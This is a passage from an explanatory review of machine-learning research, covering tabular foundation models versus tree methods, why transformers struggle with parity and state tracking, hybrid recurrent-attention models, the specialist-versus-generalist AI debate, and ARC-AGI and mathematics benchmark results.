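Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, employs several of TabArena's maintainers, but foundation models also lead in its competitors' results. On the official leaderboard of 16 November 2026, Neuralk-AI's larger open model, Seldon, with 213 million weights, ranked fourth among 109 entries, and its smaller one, with 27 million weights, ranked seventh. Both were trained only on artificial tables. Kong reported on 10 November that Mitra-v2 led the single models, a category that excludes systems combining several kinds of model.

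### Where trees still win

TabArena's datasets have at most 100,000 training rows, and the test rows are a random sample. In practice, a hospital may want predictions from a model trained only on other hospitals' records. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, that includes such grouped data, predictions about later periods, and tables with up to a million training rows. Foundation models clearly beat the other methods on half of its 142 datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. Trees or neural networks trained on the table itself won on the remaining 42.

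Foundation models also seemed weaker at predicting later periods, but 57% of the datasets that tested this had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers considered all the properties together, only large size and grouped data made a significant difference. The result for large tables fits the general pattern that a good prior matters most when data are scarce. With enough rows, a learner trained on the table itself can find patterns that were rare in the artificial tables.

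TabPFN-3.5 later took first place overall on a reduced version of BeyondArena, but tuned neural networks still had the highest ratings on grouped data, data from later periods and large tables. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best other methods on grouped data and data from later periods. Trees are therefore no longer always the strongest alternative where foundation models struggle.

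Trees still do better on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, two collections of clinical records, compared with 0.792 and 0.759 for TabPFN-3. On smaller medical datasets about diabetes and heart disease, TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher.

The clearest remaining advantage of trees is fast prediction. Default CatBoost predicts 1,000 rows in 0.02 seconds, about 22 times faster than TabPFN-3.5, and doesn't need a graphics processor. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that foundation models were the most accurate family, but that trees and tuned neural networks were often the better choice when training resources or prediction time were limited. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that Google's TabFM forecast companies'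 earnings more accurately than every tree model tested, though several tree models were faster.

### One model for many tables

These results support the claim that one trained model can handle a wide range of tables. They are weaker evidence for a general architecture, because the best networks have parts adapted to tabular data, unlike the image networks that Goldblum and colleagues tried on tables.

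The results also do not show that one trained model can do everything. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Czarnecki (2026) gave a leading language model complete training and test tables in its prompt and had it predict the labels in a single pass, without tools. Czarnecki made versions of 31 datasets with different numbers of columns by randomly mixing the original columns. The language model was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. Neither the table's format nor the way the model reads numbers explained the failure. A language model with tools could run XGBoost or TabPFN instead, but the useful bias would then come from that program.

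Training on artificial data is general in another sense, because developers can apply it to different kinds of problem by inventing different data. They still need to know enough about those problems to invent suitable examples. *Seldon TFM family* notes that a network trained this way works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the artificial ones.

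## Parity and state tracking, which transformers learn badly

Transformers do well on language, images and tables, but two much simpler tasks are hard for them when they have to answer without writing out any steps. Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. For example, 10110 has three ones, so the answer is yes. State tracking means working out the situation after a series of changes, as in the game where someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups. If the ball starts in position 1 and the swaps are 1–3, 2–3 and 1–2, it moves to position 3, then 2, then back to 1.

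Parity is the simplest kind of state tracking. Each 1 in the input flips a light switch, each 0 leaves it alone, and the task is to say whether the light is on at the end.

A network can fail at such tasks because no setting of its weights solves them, or because training does not find a setting that does. Training may also find a solution that works on inputs of the lengths seen in training but not on longer ones. Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalisation.

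### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers however long the input is. Each layer processes all the elements at once, so only the layers run one after another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 (or, in another version, at most k), where k is fixed for each gate. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. They proved that a threshold circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. The circuit's depth stays the same as the input grows, and its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC⁰ is the set of problems that such circuits can solve.

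Constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate transformers, mainly because attention adds up information from many elements, and threshold circuits can add any number of values in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a constant amount to the circuit's depth, and the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than anyone uses in practice.

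Parity is in TC⁰. For five bits, a row of five gates can check whether there are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ones, with one gate for each threshold. On 10110 these gates output 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting the outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The result is 1 for any odd number of ones and 0 for any even number. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth, so the theorem does not explain why transformers have trouble with parity.

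Tracking cups is different because the order of the changes matters. If the first two swaps in the example happen in the opposite order, the ball ends in position 3 instead of 1. One can break the problem into stages that need only counting when there are up to four cups, but not when there are five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in a larger class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five cups, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

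The limit rests on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most experts believe. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong limits on TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about how hard it is to compute certain polynomials. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

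The five-cup problem can also appear in more familiar tasks, such as following a program that swaps variables or a story in which people trade belongings. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how to encode it in a chess game, using 12 moves to exchange two of five pieces on the back row. Anyone who can work out the final board from the list of moves can therefore also track five cups. This holds when the list gives only the starting and target squares of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

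Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and 1,000 would take ten. If each round needed two layers, a 32-layer transformer could in principle track 2¹⁶, or 65,536, swaps. The theorem alone does not explain failures on short inputs, where the problem is more likely to be learning.

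### Why training has trouble with parity

Researchers have built a transformer for parity by hand, but training did not find that solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with a measure called average sensitivity. For a function with two possible answers, it is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. Changing any bit always alters parity, so its sensitivity equals the number of bits. Majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, depends on a single bit only when the count is close:

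| Function | Average sensitivity, 5 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | 101 |
| Majority | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

A transformer has trouble with sensitive functions because attention averages over elements. Suppose an early layer calculates the share of ones in the input. One extra 1 changes this share by 0.05 for 20 bits, and by 0.001 for 1,000 bits. Later layers have to give opposite answers for neighbouring values, so they must magnify these differences. An error in the weights that shifts the share by 0.001 is harmless at 20 bits, but at 1,000 bits it amounts to miscounting by one, which makes every answer wrong.

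Layer normalisation can do the magnifying, because it divides a layer's numbers by how much they vary, and this divisor can be very small. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing parity needs larger weights or more magnification as the input grows. They then measure how much the output changes when one moves the weights a tiny distance in a random direction. For outputs of +1 and −1, on very long inputs, they show that

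average squared change in output ≥ average sensitivity / number of bits

apart from a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity the right-hand side is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority it shrinks towards zero, so the theorem sets no limit there.

Weights that compute parity therefore occupy a narrow, unstable region. Random starting weights rarely fall into it, and to the extent that training favours broad regions where small changes do little harm, it is unlikely to settle there. Generalising to longer inputs is harder still, because even if some setting of the weights is right at every length, a network with weights very close to that setting fails once inputs are long enough.

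Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. The networks that learned parity were less stable on longer strings. Those that learned majority, the first bit or the average of the bits were orders of magnitude more stable, and string length had little effect on their stability. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly at the same point that the network became unstable.

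In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers generalised to the remaining inputs with functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. This is a form of the simplicity bias found in other neural networks, and it is often useful because many real tasks have low sensitivity. For example, changing one word of a news article seldom changes its topic. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have limited sensitivity.

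Their explanation fits the experiments well, but the theorem describes the neighbourhood of a solution, not the path training takes. It also covers only transformers in which every element can attend to all the others. The proof does not extend to models that let elements attend only to earlier ones, as models that generate text usually do.

### Recurrent networks and their limited memory

A recurrent network carries a memory, called its state, from one element to the next. Parity requires only one bit of state. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and, unlike transformers, still get it right on strings longer than those in training.

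The best-known comparison, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), is now mainly of historical interest. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested whether what the models learned held on longer inputs. They compared transformers, plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. They grouped the tasks by the kind of memory needed to solve them. Some, such as parity, need a fixed amount. Others, such as reversing a string, need a stack, where only the most recently added item can be removed. The hardest need a tape that can be read and written more freely.

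The added memory let networks solve harder kinds of task. More training data did not help some of the other architectures with these tasks, even when they could fit the training data perfectly. More data had helped transformers overtake convolutional networks on images, but here it did not make up for the missing inductive bias.

Recurrent networks, by contrast, are weak at recall. A network whose state holds 1,000 bits cannot correctly copy every string of 1,001 bits, because the state has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values and there are twice as many strings. Transformers avoid this by keeping a record of every earlier element, which takes far more memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that one standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes for an input of about 32,000 tokens (fragments of text), while one of their recurrent layers needs 1.05 mebibytes at any length. According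 to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), models with a fixed-size state do worse than attention at copying, looking up the value that goes with a key, and finding one sentence in a long document.

### State-space models

Ordinary recurrent networks are also slow to train on long texts, since they can't start on one element before finishing the last. State-space models use a simpler update that computers can calculate in parallel:

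hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the state (a list of numbers), and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices (tables of numbers) that determine how much of the old state to keep and how to add the new input. Some researchers expected these models to track state as well as older recurrent networks do.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two well-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, are confined to TC⁰, like transformers. S4 uses the same matrix A at every step, so the combined effect of many steps is a power of A. Mamba's matrix depends on the input, but it only multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor, so the combined effect on each number is a product of ordinary numbers. A threshold circuit can calculate either in constant depth. Swapping cups means moving numbers from one place in the state to another, and the result depends on the order of the swaps, so neither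 shortcut works.

The researchers also tested this experimentally. Each network read a sequence of operations and had to give the combined result after each one. The operations came from one of three sets of 60. The first set consists of rearrangements of five objects, and combining them is as hard as the five-cup problem. In the second, the order of the operations matters, but the problem is in TC⁰. The third and easiest is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy.

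A one-layer recurrent network was enough for all three sets at every length. On the two sets where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer series. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

The theory predicts the result for rearrangements of five objects. But these models also needed more layers on the set within TC⁰, so a failure to learn does not show that a problem is outside TC⁰. Either these architectures cannot represent everything in TC⁰, or they can represent the solution but training has trouble finding it. The experiment also does not test length generalisation, because the researchers trained new models for each length.

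### Negative eigenvalues

A state-space model can avoid the limit if the input can change how its matrix mixes the numbers in the state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built such a model, and a single layer learned all three sets of operations. They left open whether it would be practical for large language models.

A cheaper repair starts from Gated DeltaNet, a kind of recurrent layer used in several recent language models. As *SinkState* (2026) describes it, the layer first makes the whole state fade slightly, then changes it along one direction chosen by the current input, and finally adds new information. The size of the change along that direction is a number g. For two entries a and b of the state, and the direction that compares them, the change is

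(a, b) → (a − g(a − b)/2, b + g(a − b)/2)

Let (1, 0) mean that the ball is under the first cup. With g = 1, the result is (0.5, 0.5), and the ball's position is lost. With g = 2, the result is (0, 1), so the cups have been swapped.

The original Gated DeltaNet keeps g between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi and colleagues (2024) proposed doubling this range to between 0 and 2. Each step multiplies the difference a − b by 1 − g, an eigenvalue of the update. When g exceeds 1, this factor is negative, so the larger entry becomes the smaller one.

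The same change helps with parity. A layer can store the parity as the sign of a number, multiplying the number by a negative factor at each 1 and leaving it nearly unchanged at each 0. Layers whose factors are never negative cannot flip the sign this way. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, by Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, includes Mamba in this group.

Since g stays below 2, the swaps are never quite exact. With g = 1.98 the factor is −0.98, so 100 swaps of the same two cups reduce the difference between the entries to 13%, and 1,000 swaps reduce it to about two billionths. The sign is still right, but other contributions to the state can easily obscure it. The repair lets the model represent state tracking, but it does not guarantee that a trained model will generalise to sequences of arbitrary length.

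### Mixing attention with recurrence

Many recent language models combine recurrent and attention layers, usually with several recurrent layers for each attention layer. These hybrids can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. For example, a program might shuffle five variables and then use one of them to look up an entry in a long list. The model has to track the shuffling and recall the list.

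Merrill, Li and colleagues tested the idea at scale by building Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion weights. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the transformer Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and trained the model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer.

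On RULER, which tests how well a model uses long inputs, the scores were:

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same extension method | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, new extension method | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The extension method adapts a model to longer inputs. The new method removes the explicit information about each token's position, which the recurrent layers can partly supply. The hybrid's advantage at 64K tokens is 14 points with the new method, but 6 when both models use the same method. The attention layers that the researchers replaced could also attend to only the previous 4,096 tokens, so the comparison does not show that the hybrid would beat a transformer with unrestricted attention in every layer.

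These are large gains for a change of architecture, and the two models are otherwise closely matched. But MMLU doesn't test state tracking, so it is unclear how much of the gains come from the hybrid's greater expressive power. Merrill, Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a more expressive architecture should learn more efficiently even on unrelated tasks. Other explanations are possible, and some other successful hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet or a close variant without the negative eigenvalues.

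Experiments on trained hybrids suggest that attention and recurrence do different jobs. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, researchers let a model read a text, erased either the attention layers' record or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. They conclude that the model cannot use the recurrent state as a memory to look things up in. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) adds that the recurrent layers still contribute to recall, because they build the query that attention uses to find information.

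### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also solve these tasks without changing its architecture if it writes intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can build on the last one's result. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limit does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

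For parity, the model can write the parity of the bits so far. At each step the new result is 1 if exactly one of the current bit and the previous result is 1. For 10110 this gives:

| Step | Current bit | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each step depends on only two bits, however long the string is, so its sensitivity stays low. Hahn and Rofin prove that the same holds for any machine with a fixed number of possible states. This includes the cups task, where the model writes the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the old one and the current swap. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to write out parity step by step, the networks remained stable on strings of around 300 bits.

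The model has to take one step per bit or swap. A 1,000-bit string therefore takes 1,000 passes through the network, which must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. The text the model attends to also grows with each step. Reading 1,000 bits involves about 500,000 pairs of elements in each attention calculation, and writing 1,000 results adds about 1.5 million.

Handling several bits per step means fewer steps. Transformers learn the parity of a small, fixed number of bits well, so a model could process five at a time and finish a 1,000-bit string in 200 steps. Each step would be more sensitive than if it handled one bit, but its sensitivity still wouldn't grow with the length of the string.

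Errors also build up. If a model tracking cups has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. Chain of thought makes long problems solvable in principle, but reliable answers still require very accurate steps.

### Which limits belong to the architecture

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the limit on tracking five cups comes from the transformer's fixed number of layers, and no amount of training data can remove it for a single pass. The limit disappears when the same network writes out its steps, so it does not show that a trained transformer cannot track state.

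Parity is also hard because of the architecture, though the obstacle is its inductive bias rather than what it can represent. Training on the intermediate results avoids the problem by replacing one very sensitive function with many insensitive ones, but someone has to know a suitable series of steps, or the model has to discover one.

Recurrent networks recall poorly because their state has a fixed size. Writing out steps helps less with recall, because a model cannot write down details that its state has already lost. It would have to read the input again or use attention.

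Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues show that giving up a little parallelism may be enough to avoid these limits, since combining 1,000 updates in pairs takes only ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal also raised the possibility that the limits are a useful bias, because they narrow the set of functions a transformer can learn, but had no evidence for this. Olmo Hybrid's results are some evidence against it, at least for language.

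## The dispute over specialist and general systems

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". They disagree partly about words and partly about whether developers should build one system for everything or many specialised ones.

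The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's argument that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the no free lunch theorems imply. But he found it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

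### The case for specialists

LeCun and three co-authors set out his side more fully in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution fitted humans for a narrow range of tasks and that people overlook their own limits because they measure ability against other people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

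Advocates of specialist systems infer from the no free lunch theorems that no system can be good at every computable task. That is correct, but it doesn't favour specialists over the kind of generalist that anyone wants to build. Such a generalist could ignore functions that have no pattern, just as a system specialised for proteins does.

The next premise in the case for specialists is that resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few should do better. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of a model's capacity, of which 90 go to skills that all ten share. Ten specialists need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist needs 190. The generalist is the better choice if total capacity is scarce, but only the specialists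 are possible if no single model can have more than 100 units. The argument for specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common and how large a single model can be.

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. In a simple case, a model has one weight w, and its losses on two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Two separate models can each reach a loss of 0, one with w = 1 and the other with w = −1. A single model trained equally on both tasks settles at w = 0 and has a loss of 1 on each. Giving the model a second weight and a way to tell the tasks apart removes the conflict.

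Many large language models use a more elaborate version of this remedy. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an acknowledgement that breadth requires specialisation. But the router and the experts are parts of one trained model, and the usual training does not require an expert to correspond to a subject such as biology. Goldfeder and colleagues also write that a system for folding both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". That exception makes their view consistent with almost any successful generalist.

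Goldfeder and colleagues' main practical example is AlphaFold, a very successful specialist. However, the methods it beat at CASP14 also specialised in proteins, so its victory is weak evidence of how a generalist would have done. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson and predict that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build such specialists, but they still expect the systems to benefit from concentrating on proteins. SimpleFold fits this description, since it uses standard transformer blocks but was trained only on proteins.

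Another argument for specialised agents comes from the theory of planning. Finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. A specialised agent can avoid many of the hard cases by restricting the situations and goals it handles. This is a good argument against expecting to solve arbitrary planning problems with little computation, though a general agent could also use shortcuts when it recognises a familiar kind of problem.

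### The Turing-machine argument

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. With the right program, it can compute anything that any other computer can. Hassabis argued that human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains come close to this ideal. They add that even if brains do, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rough count supports the point that finite systems are limited in this way. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) settings. There are 2^(2⁵⁰), or about 2^(1.1 × 10¹⁵), ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs, so the model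 can represent only a vanishingly small share of these functions. The same limit applies to a specialist model of that size, so the count does not help decide between specialist and general systems.

Hassabis's argument has a different weakness. A system that can compute a function may not be able to learn it, as transformers' trouble with parity shows. Solomonoff induction eventually learns any computable pattern, but it may do so too late to be useful. How much data a learner needs depends on its inductive bias, which the Turing-machine argument doesn't address.

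### What they disagree about

Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "general". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Goldfeder and colleagues call such definitions inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This is at least as ambitious as Hassabis's goal. The main difference is that they would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, while he emphasises what it can do.

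Hassabis and LeCun also agree on more than their exchange suggests. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. LeCun went further and said large language models would never reach human-like intelligence. In his view, they do well because "language is easy", but they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions. His new company is trying to build such models from video.

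There are two substantive disagreements. The first is whether a different kind of architecture is necessary, as LeCun thinks, or a few additions will be enough, as Hassabis expects. The second is whether many specialised systems working together will outperform a single broad one, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect. Neither question has a mathematical answer.

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, made a more careful case for specialists in a 2022 interview. He agreed with LeCun that nothing can be good at every possible task, but said no one had proved this for the tasks people care about. He thought a system might become somewhat more general than humans. Still, he expected separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation, because language models had transferred their skills well to related tasks but no one had shown that they could transfer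 them to everything.

Richards cited DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on games, robot control and text. He read its results as showing that training within a field helped more with new tasks in that field than training on everything did. This is unsurprising for a fixed amount of data, since more relevant examples usually help more. The results don't show what would happen with a much larger model and more data. Richards said that if scaling up by another couple of orders of magnitude eliminated the silly mistakes of current models, he would consider that scale might be enough. His version of the argument can therefore be tested, unlike one that appeals to all possible functions.

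### Small networks built for the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of how well a system learns unfamiliar rules. The researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Case and Danger describe the first two versions in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and erase the rest. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting and movement. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle.

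With so few examples, the solver's bias matters a great deal, so these puzzles should suit a system designed for them. In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million weights. Two connected modules, one meant for slow planning and the other for fast detailed work, produce a draft answer, which the system refines in an outer loop. The researchers trained it on examples from 960 puzzles, including the solved examples (but not the test answers) from the 400 puzzles on which they tested it. They added rotated, flipped and recoloured copies.

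HRM is a small network whose developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, checked this on hidden puzzles. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.68 per puzzle. The costs are fairly high for a network this small because they include training.

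ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which affected its score. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about 5 percentage points. The outer loop had a much larger effect. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and increasing the number of passes from one to eight doubled the score. When ARC Prize trained the system only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from training on the puzzles it had to solve, and little from its brain-inspired design.

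When the network answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the puzzle's examples. It learned to associate that number with a rule during training, so it cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without further training. The system is therefore general only in the sense that the same design can learn many rules.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the system into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers as working notes. In each cycle it updates the notes six times and uses them to revise the draft. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The general model Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 37.0% and 4.9%, while a much larger one, Grok 4, had scored 66.7% and 16.0%.

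More capacity made the tiny network worse. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples, doubling the number of layers while reducing the number of repetitions lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Using a mixture of experts also did serious damage. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes such results to overfitting. She also tried replacing attention with fully connected layers that mix information across the grid:

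| Test | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Mazes | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 7.8% | 2.4% |

A Sudoku grid has 81 squares, while the mazes and the largest ARC grids have 900. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that the fully connected layers have too much capacity for the larger grids. This comparison is good evidence that no single design is best for very small networks with little data, even among puzzles that look alike.

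Like its predecessor, the Tiny Recursive Model depends on prior exposure to each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the correct identification number with a blank or random one. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 percentage points to its score. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the original training took more than 48 hours on four H100 chips, far more computation than the 2025 ARC Prize contest allowed.

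### General models on the same puzzles

At the end of 2025, adapting a general model to the puzzles still helped a lot. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a system from the company Poetiq that added its own prompts and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The system solved 75% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 15 percentage points more than the previous best, at a cost of under $8 per puzzle.

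General models have since improved a great deal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, with models from Google and Anthropic close behind. The list gives no costs, but ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier 2026 model, scored 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.74 per puzzle.

Specialised systems have improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest and that the best reached 91.25%, compared with the previous winner's 24.03%. Their systems are open source and can run offline. The contest budget was $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

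Case and Danger's AlexNot specialises in a different way. It uses an evolutionary search, with no neural network, to look for programs that compress the examples well, meaning short programs that make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors based on ideas people share guide the search. The preference for short programs resembles Solomonoff induction, but AlexNot searches a restricted set of programs and stops after about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

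| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) | 2% | $1.68 |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7.8% (public puzzles) | Not given |
| AlexNot (2026) | 13.3% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort (2026) | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Best contest system (2026) | 91.25% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 95.8% | Not given |

The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences mean little. The figures also don't show how much developers had trained the general models on similar puzzles. Even so, the results count against the claim that specialised systems are more accurate. In 2025 a network with 7 million weights could beat many general models, but a year later the leading general models were ahead of every specialised system in the table.

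Specialist systems have a stronger case on cost. Opus 4.8 cost about 78,000 times as much as AlexNot per puzzle attempted. Per puzzle solved, Opus cost about $3.80 and AlexNot about $0.00026, though AlexNot left most puzzles unsolved. The two approaches can also complement each other. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

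### From AlphaProof to general models in mathematics

Systems for mathematics have moved in the same direction. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a pre-trained language model with the reinforcement learning method of AlphaZero, which learns from its own successes and failures. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

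In 2025, DeepMind reported that an advanced version of Gemini, its general language model, had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions, so it was a general model with some specialisation.

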